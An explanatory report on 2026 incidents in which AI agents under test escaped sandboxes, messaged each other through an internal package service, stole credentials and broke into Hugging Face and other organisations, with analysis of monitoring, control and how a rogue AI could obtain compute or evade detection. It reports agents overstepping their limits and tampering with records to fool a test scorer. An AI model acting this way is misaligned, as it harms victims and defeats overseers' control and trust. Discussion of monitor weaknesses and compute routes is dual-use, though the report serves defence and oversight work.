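The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They ran in sandboxes without a direct internet connection, but they could get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, agents began using it to leave each other notes and to reach the internet. OpenAI says one of its teams saw both uses around May 26.

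On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigators correctly traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use crashed Artifactory. Responders discovered how much control the agents had only after the crash, and then took the service offline.

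OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. The responders had fixed the flaw they found, but the agents used a different one. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

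On June 27, the tool had already found the problem and people had identified the cause, so a better detector would not have helped much. They may have been less worried because the test was supposed to involve hacking. A bank would have less reason to dismiss the same alert, though it would also have many more false alarms to check.

### The weekend attack on Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted material about their test. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed on the internet and shared them on a new message board. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Early on Saturday, July 11, they first obtained secret credentials from a Hugging Face server. They ran their first command on the company's systems that afternoon, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

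noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes the company's detailed reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Of about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, 7,677 took place on that Saturday. The agents gained much of their access through ordinary mistakes, including a shared account that someone had accidentally given far too much power. Several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody put their signals together or raised their priority in time.

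An AI system eventually connected the signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the break-in through a language model that it uses to sort important security signals from the daily noise. The disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access and nearly 58 hours after secrets were taken from the first server. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

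Hugging Face also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the attack was shrinking before the company cut it off. METR found that activity peaked on Saturday and that many of the agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of every central coordinator it identified. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together. The agents had also found little that helped them with the test. Some were still copying source code early on Monday, so the response mattered, but Hugging Face didn't have to stop a sustained attack by 700 agents.

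The damage was limited. The company's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently related to the test or a similar one. But 58 hours would be plenty of time for an AI trying to copy itself elsewhere, since sending five terabytes of model weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours.

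### How the companies connected their investigations

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know whose model was responsible or that no human had ordered the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believed the company had caught the agents before the humans behind them got involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

OpenAI didn't know who the attacker was either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, to ask whether it was a victim. It learned several days later that its agents were the attackers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI.

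The discovery began on Sunday, July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the company's network. Agents running a different unreleased model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created.

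On July 20, OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found during the cleanup. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in there, and the companies realized that day that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. It published its full technical report on August 26.

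This cooperation would be harder to repeat against an escaped copy. Hugging Face could learn who had attacked it because OpenAI had logs, found the same credentials and was willing to talk. If a rogue AI were running on rented servers, there might be nobody who could supply that evidence. OpenAI could also stop its agents by shutting down its own computers, though even that took a while. The company reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, then found another version still in use on July 29.

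### The model that would read the logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, too many for people to read quickly. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Noze and the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both identify the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, though people sometimes describe the safeguards as OpenAI's.

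The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. With the model's help, Hugging Face finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. The agents had disguised and encrypted much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. GLM-5.2 helped the engineers decode the traffic and find the rest.

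The refusals hindered the investigation more than the detection, since Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in. Still, investigators need to know which credentials an intruder has stolen before they can be sure of locking it out. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack. Some programs also give vetted defenders less restricted models, but a company has to join one beforehand.

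Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, concludes more broadly that defenders need such models because attackers ignore safeguards anyway. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it wrote that the experience isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The case is somewhat encouraging for defenders whose AI is slightly behind the attackers'. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the attackers were running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that did most of the work. Reconstructing an attack from its logs may take less skill than carrying it out. But a weaker model might not have recognized the attack while it was happening, when the evidence was incomplete and mixed with normal traffic.

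### Whether more monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of hacking, cheating or deception. An alert on Friday, July 10, would have left time to stop the tests before the attack began.

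OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. But OpenAI made it after studying how this attack happened, and a monitor usually looks better on a case its designers already understand. The claim also lacks outside confirmation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. METR says that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the investigation's scope.

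Staff also have to act on alerts. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, but staff let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. Pausing within an hour would be a large improvement on July's response, if staff follow the rule even when pausing an expensive experiment is inconvenient.

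The monitoring could become less reliable if agents learn to hide their actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data intended to tamper with the records of their work, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read. The deception was aimed at the test's automatic scorer, and METR found little sign that the agents meant to disguise their written reasoning. A model might disguise its reasoning if it had evidence that people were reading it in order to stop the model. If the model escaped to other hardware, its developer couldn't read its reasoning at all.

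### Quicker and slower discoveries

ROME, an AI agent on Alibaba's servers, appeared to be mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which watches for suspicious network traffic, flagged attempts to reach internal systems and signs of mining. The researchers write in their paper on the model that they first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They traced the activity to the agent by comparing the times of the alerts with their training records.

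The firewall caught ROME without help from an equally capable AI. Human thieves often use stolen cloud accounts for cryptocurrency mining, so cloud providers already know what to look for. A rogue AI that used stolen processors to run more copies of itself might look more like a normal customer.

The Australian government was much slower to learn that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government didn't find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of at least two months would give a rogue AI plenty of time to use whatever it had stolen, whether nobody had noticed the theft or somebody had noticed and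 not told the victim.

Other companies also took a long time to notice attacks. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that Anthropic's models attacked real organizations from April onward during tests run by Irregular. Neither company knew until late July. In one run, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public library. The package was available for only about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get into more systems. Even a response within an hour can be too slow when other computers install software automatically.

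Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google told the companies and the US authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The private warning was enough for the three victims to protect themselves, but other companies had no chance to check whether the same thing had happened to them.

### Agents that weren't trying to survive

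None of these cases directly tests whether defenders could catch an AI that wanted lasting independence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a better test score. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Some were also willing to sacrifice their own runs for the group, which would be strange for an AI trying to survive.

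A rogue AI with longer-term plans would probably be harder to notice. It could break into one neglected server and wait, instead of overloading Artifactory and taking thousands of actions in a day, as OpenAI's agents did. It would also have more reason to deceive people, whereas OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to mislead human reviewers.

But the agents had an unusually easy start, because OpenAI supplied all their computing power and launched new runs after old ones ended. If 64 processors can support 100 agents, an escaped AI would have to get about 450 processors before it could attack with 700 agents, and cloud providers would have a chance to notice.

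The public record is also biased toward cases that somebody detected. Suppose agents broke into ten companies and nobody noticed five of the break-ins. The record would contain only the other five, and defenders would appear to have caught every one. Months passed before Anthropic found its models' attacks, so other incidents have probably gone unnoticed. Anthropic also had its own records to search, which wouldn't exist for a copy of a model running somewhere else.

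### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used those models. METR assessed the models' abilities and alignment, and how well the companies monitored them.

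In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the AI agents it assessed plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but it didn't think they could keep one going against an active investigation. AI companies would therefore be unable to prevent every rogue deployment, but could still suppress them as long as someone was investigating.

OpenAI's experience that summer fits this conclusion. Its agents controlled Artifactory for nine days, even though an alert had gone off on the second. Once responders investigated seriously, on July 5, they took the service offline the same day. Agents returned within days because OpenAI restarted the tests, so their return isn't evidence that they could have survived on their own.

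The conclusion may not last, because the models METR studied were several months old at the time of the attack. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the persistent model behind most of the attack on June 11, almost three months after METR's assessment period ended. METR also studied agents inside AI companies, where investigators can read the logs and switch off the machines. If a copy were running on somebody else's servers, investigators would have to find it and then persuade the owner to act. Laboratory experiments can test whether a model can copy itself to such servers, but not how long its copies would last once people started looking for them.

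## Breaking into defended systems

A rogue AI can get a server without paying for it by logging in with a stolen or guessed password, or by exploiting a flaw in the server's software. Simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords were enough in most of the summer's incidents. Flaws matter more against organizations that protect their passwords well. A flaw often sits in software for years before anyone finds it. If defenders find it, they write a fix, the software's maker releases it, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker who learns about the flaw can use it against any machine that doesn't have the fix yet.

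AI has sped up finding flaws and writing fixes much more than testing and installing those fixes. A model can search code for flaws continuously and can sometimes write a fix in under an hour. But people still choose between possible fixes and test that the chosen one doesn't break anything, since a bank that installs a faulty fix may lock out its own customers. Some old equipment can't be patched at all. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. AI helps with both, and if the program crashes, the attacker can try again.

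### Finding and fixing flaws

From 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that measured how well AI can find and fix software flaws. The teams built systems that used language models to do both in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest. DARPA reports that the organizers hid 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code for the final in August 2025. Together, the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

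DARPA also gives the results of the final as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The final's percentages are consistent with a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. With a total of 70, they would be 77% and 61%.

DARPA's figure of about $152 is the cost of one successful task, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving that a flaw exists as a success, even without a patch. The same slides put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the systems patched. A single defender would probably have paid less, because every team worked on the same code. Even $8,300 is far less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies sometimes pay for a report of one serious flaw.

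The contest ended once a system had written a patch, so nobody had to persuade a software project to accept it or install it on a million machines. The systems also did worse on some real software. They wrote 11 patches for the unplanted flaws, all in Java programs, but none for the six flaws in C, an older language that still underlies much of the internet. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so they could probably fix more of these flaws now.

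In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI found many software flaws, but maintainers may have fixed few of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives figures from a critical review by VulnCheck, a security firm. Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which would mean that only about 4% had been fixed. The true share may be higher, because Mozilla alone has reported fixing 271 flaws that Anthropic's model found, and VulnCheck identified many discrepancies in Anthropic's data.

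A long queue of reports is still plausible, because somebody has to check each one. Between July 1 and mid-October, the small team that handles security for the programming language PHP published 15 flaws, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In the same period, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

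Large companies have coped better. In May, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the increase. Customers can install many of these fixes in one update, so the work of installing them hasn't grown nearly as fast as the number of flaws.

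Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled, to about 1,400. That share also reflects which flaws human criminals find worth the effort, and a capable AI might use flaws that people consider too difficult.

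### How a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space with room for 100 characters without checking the name's length. The next version adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new line and work out that a name of 101 characters overruns the space in the old version. If the maker publishes the program without its source code, an attacker can compare the machine instructions instead, which takes more skill.

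AI supplies much of that skill. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a security engineer at the PHP Foundation says that anyone can now turn a patch or a finished program into an attack much faster than before. A software maker can't prevent this by keeping the fix secret, because every user needs a copy.

The change is worst for organizations that install fixes at an ordinary speed. Suppose attackers used to need ten days to turn a fix into an attack, and AI cuts this to one day. A company that takes a week to install each fix used to be safe, but now it is exposed for six days. A company that installs fixes within hours is still safe, and one that never installs them was already exposed.

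Defenders have some ways to gain time. A web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a website, can block known forms of an attack while the site's owner tests the fix. Software makers can also give the fix to distributors early, under an embargo, so everyone can install it at the same time. But an embargo works only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.

### The PHP emergency

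In August 2026, the security firms Calif and Wiz used AI to find a pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, the software that about 70% of websites run on. In October, a broken embargo left website owners rushing to install a fix while attackers were already looking for targets. One of the flaws occurred when PHP ran out of memory at the wrong moment while handling a request. PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete, so an attacker who sent a carefully built request could take over the server.

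A developer working for the PHP Foundation had noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation now calls the delay a structural failure.

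AI ended the delay by showing the flaw was dangerous. Calif began its audit on July 30, 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later, on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik said the flaw had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

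The fix took another 71 days, although it was now the foundation's top priority. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that OpenAI attributed this to the complexity of the work, which required major changes to PHP's core. Programmers had to correct every place where the same mistake could occur, because missing one would have meant another emergency release. AI helped the team check and group the reports, but a person worked on every patch.

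The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version packaged by someone else. The fix therefore had to go through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors, who received it early under the embargo. It was due for release on October 22. The timeline below combines records from *PHP2Shell*, by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, with a statement from Amazon quoted in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026).

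| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers start circulating online |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fix a day early |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first example attack code |
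| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, publishes packages containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the foundation criticized Chainguard because its early packages let attackers study the fix before most users could install it. This was a real risk, but the packages can't explain the first attacks, since scanning had begun almost four hours earlier. The attempt on October 17 came before any of the known leaks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned about the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently, as OpenAI did on the day Calif reported them.

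Attacks increased quickly after the release. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. The number of attempts is a poor measure of danger, though. About a third of the requests Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws were self-labeled as defensive checks. Fastly also tested two patterns used to recognize the attack and found that at least 98% of the matches came from an older, unrelated attack.

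The first confirmed successful attack came within a few days, against a researcher's decoy servers, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. From October 30, attackers used the flaws against security gateways made by Check Point, where they gave themselves hidden access and installed destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). They also broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the administration pages open to the internet. These devices contain PHP, although few of their owners would think of them as websites.

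About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that more break-ins might be discovered. By November 19, suspected Chinese hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government.

Defenders fared much better than many people had feared, partly because of their own actions. Cloudflare's firewall rules were active about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Many organizations switched off their websites. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site where it published its advice.

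The difficulty of the attack also protected people. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, an attacker who wants full control has to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server runs. This would hinder an AI less if it could identify the version server by server and adapt its attack. A rogue AI that had found the flaws in August, as Calif and OpenAI did, would also have had about ten weeks to use them before anyone could install the fix.

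### What most attackers use

Most attackers don't need a flaw like the one in PHP. In September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on security, had not yet seen attacks rise as quickly as the number of patches from software makers. By November 24, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's finding that attackers combine free hacking tools such as Artex with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The agents work quickly, search thoroughly and cost little to run.

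None of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the agents searching for systems open to the internet and trying lists of weak passwords, often without using known, unpatched flaws. They also produced a lot of unusual activity that defenders can easily detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

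The attacks have nevertheless done serious damage. Artex was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The British prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, was "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to the Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

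The damage is compatible with the NCSC's finding, because the advice protects only organizations that follow it. A large organization may have thousands of accounts and servers, and an agent that tries all of them needs to find only one weak password that was overlooked. The organization could use AI to search for the same weaknesses first. A defender with comparable AI should usually win this kind of contest, because a weak password is easy to change once someone knows about it.

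However, the NCSC can assess only the attacks that somebody noticed, so it probably misses more of the quiet ones. The attackers it describes also mostly used cheap models. An escaped copy of a leading model could try weak passwords first and then look for new flaws where the passwords were strong.

CSET's 2025 survey of the cyber offense-defense balance listed advantages for both attackers and defenders. But in September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said he expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. He also warned that automated defenses would struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

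### Well-run networks

A test that AISI published on December 1, 2026 suggests that careful preparation alone no longer keeps a leading model out. The simulated company, Zero Energy, had separate networks for corporate work, management and research, encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious programs. AISI designed it with security experts and planted no route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

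OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran experiments on the services they encountered and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

The models had several advantages that they might not have against a real company. AISI had switched off their safeguards, although a rogue AI might not have any either. One of Windows' main protections was also off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, and nobody was using it for work. Most importantly, the blocking software ran automatically, with no security team, human or AI, to investigate its warnings or try to remove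 the intruder.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, watch their networks continuously and be able to isolate a compromised system without interrupting essential services.

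The test makes a fast response more important. Hugging Face took nearly 58 hours to cut off July's intruders, and an intruder that needs only 15 hours would have finished long before that. But if the company's own AI sent a reliable warning in the third hour and someone isolated the affected machines in the fourth, that could stop the attack before the intruder carried out most of its 15-hour plan.

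A defender can also use the same model to attack its own network first. At $168 a run, 100 practice attacks would cost about $16,800, which a bank or cloud provider could easily afford. The defender could then close the routes the model found and test again, though new software and new employees would keep creating other weaknesses.

### Neglected systems

The outlook is much worse for systems that nobody maintains. When PHP released its fix in October, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The project also published basic fixes for some of these old versions, but website owners had to know about them and be able to install them. People who rent space on a shared server had to wait for the company that runs it to install the fix. By November 19, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to the security firm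 Censys, cited in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

Some of these machines will probably never get the fix. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz points to the many devices with PHP built in and the many old, forgotten applications. Better AI could adapt a fix to an old version in minutes, but it can't install the fix on a server unless the owner gives it access, and many owners have forgotten that their servers exist.

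This leaves a rogue AI more than 25 million servers to target. If it broke into only one in a thousand, it would have 25,000. Most ordinary web servers are too weak to run a large model, but the AI could still use them to hide its location, store data or attack other networks. These servers would remain open to attack even if every bank and cloud provider installed each fix within an hour.

Other companies can protect some neglected systems without the owners' help. A hosting company can update thousands of customers' websites at once, and a firewall provider such as Cloudflare can block an attack on a site that nobody has updated for years. Internet providers could also disconnect machines that are attacking others. But a firewall protects only servers whose traffic passes through it, and the NCSC's advice to take neglected systems offline works only if someone is responsible for them. That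 advice is also hard to follow when an old system runs something essential. Some of the oldest equipment in energy companies, for example, dates from before anyone expected to connect it to the internet.

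## Getting computers: cloud accounts, stolen access and insecure devices

Most of the neglected servers that a rogue AI could hack are too weak to run it. It could instead rent suitable processors, use someone else's cloud account, or link many weak devices together. Renting is the most ordinary option, since any AI startup does it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100 processors at $5 to $8 an hour. One copy of a five-terabyte model needs 64 of these processors, which would cost about $3,800 to $6,100 a day at that rate. A small open-weight model can run on a single older A100 processor for $24 to $48 a day. A cloud provider is much more likely to ask questions about an order for 64 processors than an order for one.

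### How a provider checks its customers

A provider usually starts by asking for a payment card and confirming an email address and phone number. It can compare the cardholder's country with the location of the internet connection, and look for other accounts that share the same card or device, since criminals often open many at once. New customers get a quota, which limits how many machines they can run. The quota for the most powerful processors is often zero until the customer asks for more. If a week-old account asked for 64 H100s, a salesperson would probably ask what the company does.

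Once the machines are running, the provider can see how busy the processors are, how much data moves in and out, and which outside addresses the machines contact, all without opening the customer's files. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors fully busy and often involves contact with known mining services. Hacking tends to produce scans of many addresses, followed by complaints from the operators of other networks. Alibaba's firewall detected the ROME agent through signals like these.

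A rogue AI that rented processors only to run itself would look more like a legitimate AI company. Cloud abuse detection therefore works much better against an AI that commits crimes from the rented machines than against one that only runs there and attacks from somewhere else.

Quotas are a stronger defense against a large model. A model too big for one server has to pass intermediate results between processors for every word it produces, so the processors need very fast connections. If the AI rented 64 single processors from a dozen providers, together they would have enough memory but would run the model extremely slowly, so the AI needs one provider to give one customer many machines in the same place.

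When a customer requests more than a few processors, the cloud provider can use comparable AI to check who they are. Interviewing every such customer would take a lot of staff time, but a capable AI could do it cheaply, look up the company in an official register and call its listed phone number. A rogue AI could invent a convincing startup, with a website and a chief executive who appears on video, but it would have more trouble inventing five years of tax filings. It could avoid that problem by recruiting someone who already owned a real company.

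### Customer checks required by law

US banks have to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a similar duty for US companies that rent out computing. The bureau, which runs US export controls, was carrying out a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

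Under the proposal, providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) says they would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Foreign resellers would have to do the same, and the US provider would be accountable for them. Providers would also have to report foreign customers whose rentals could train a large AI model with dangerous capabilities. Because the checks were for foreign customers, a rogue AI with a stolen American identity might have faced less scrutiny.

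The proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed it as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

Many companies opposed the rule. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, they warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States, and some said their existing precautions were enough. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the rule could weaken security by diverting effort from finding attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that stayed hidden for a long time by using valid accounts. Checking new customers won't stop an attacker who logs in as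 an existing one, but it may still hinder an AI that has no account to steal.

In November 2026, the bureau issued a different rule about rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule greatly narrows that exemption.

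The US license requirement for remote access to computing power would do little directly against a rogue AI. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will give customers tied to China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A rogue AI renting 64 would be at about a twelfth of that, and whether the rule applies depends on which country controls the customer.

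US export controls on overseas cloud computing could still help indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that data centers may now need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing power. If data centers keep such records, investigators could use them to start looking for an escaped model.

### Whether providers can police a few machines

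People who think providers can police this market point out that the hardware is concentrated. A useful coding or hacking agent needs expensive processors, and most owners of these processors want to rent them out openly. If criminals started renting on a large scale, the big rental services would have to crack down on them. Rich countries could press other governments to act against providers that refused. Heavily sanctioned countries might ignore that pressure, but they have few advanced processors and many uses of their own for them.

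The main argument on the other side is that a rogue AI doesn't need many machines. Small providers, and marketplaces where people rent out spare processors, may compete by offering quick sign-up. Some accept cryptocurrency, so customers don't need a bank account, though these providers can still ask for identification. Palisade, Air and colleagues' research group, ran one experiment using machines in four countries from three smaller providers, Hyperstack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. A rogue AI that one such provider turned away could try another.

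The disagreement is partly about how much computing power a rogue AI would need to rent. Relatively few companies can supply 64 linked H100s, and an order worth more than $100,000 a month justifies a careful check. A customer who spends $40 a day on one A100 is hard to tell apart from thousands of students and small businesses. Providers could therefore plausibly keep a leading model from running on rented machines while missing many smaller models. That protection becomes less reassuring if small models keep improving.

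### Using someone else's account

An intruder who steals the login to an established cloud account gets an account that has already passed the sign-up checks and may have a large quota. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several thefts of this kind in 2026. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

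At the rental prices above, $1 million would rent 64 H100s for five to nine months. But the thieves spent some of the money on access to commercial AI models. That is less useful to an escaped AI, because the access would let it send questions to those models but wouldn't give it anywhere to load its own weights.

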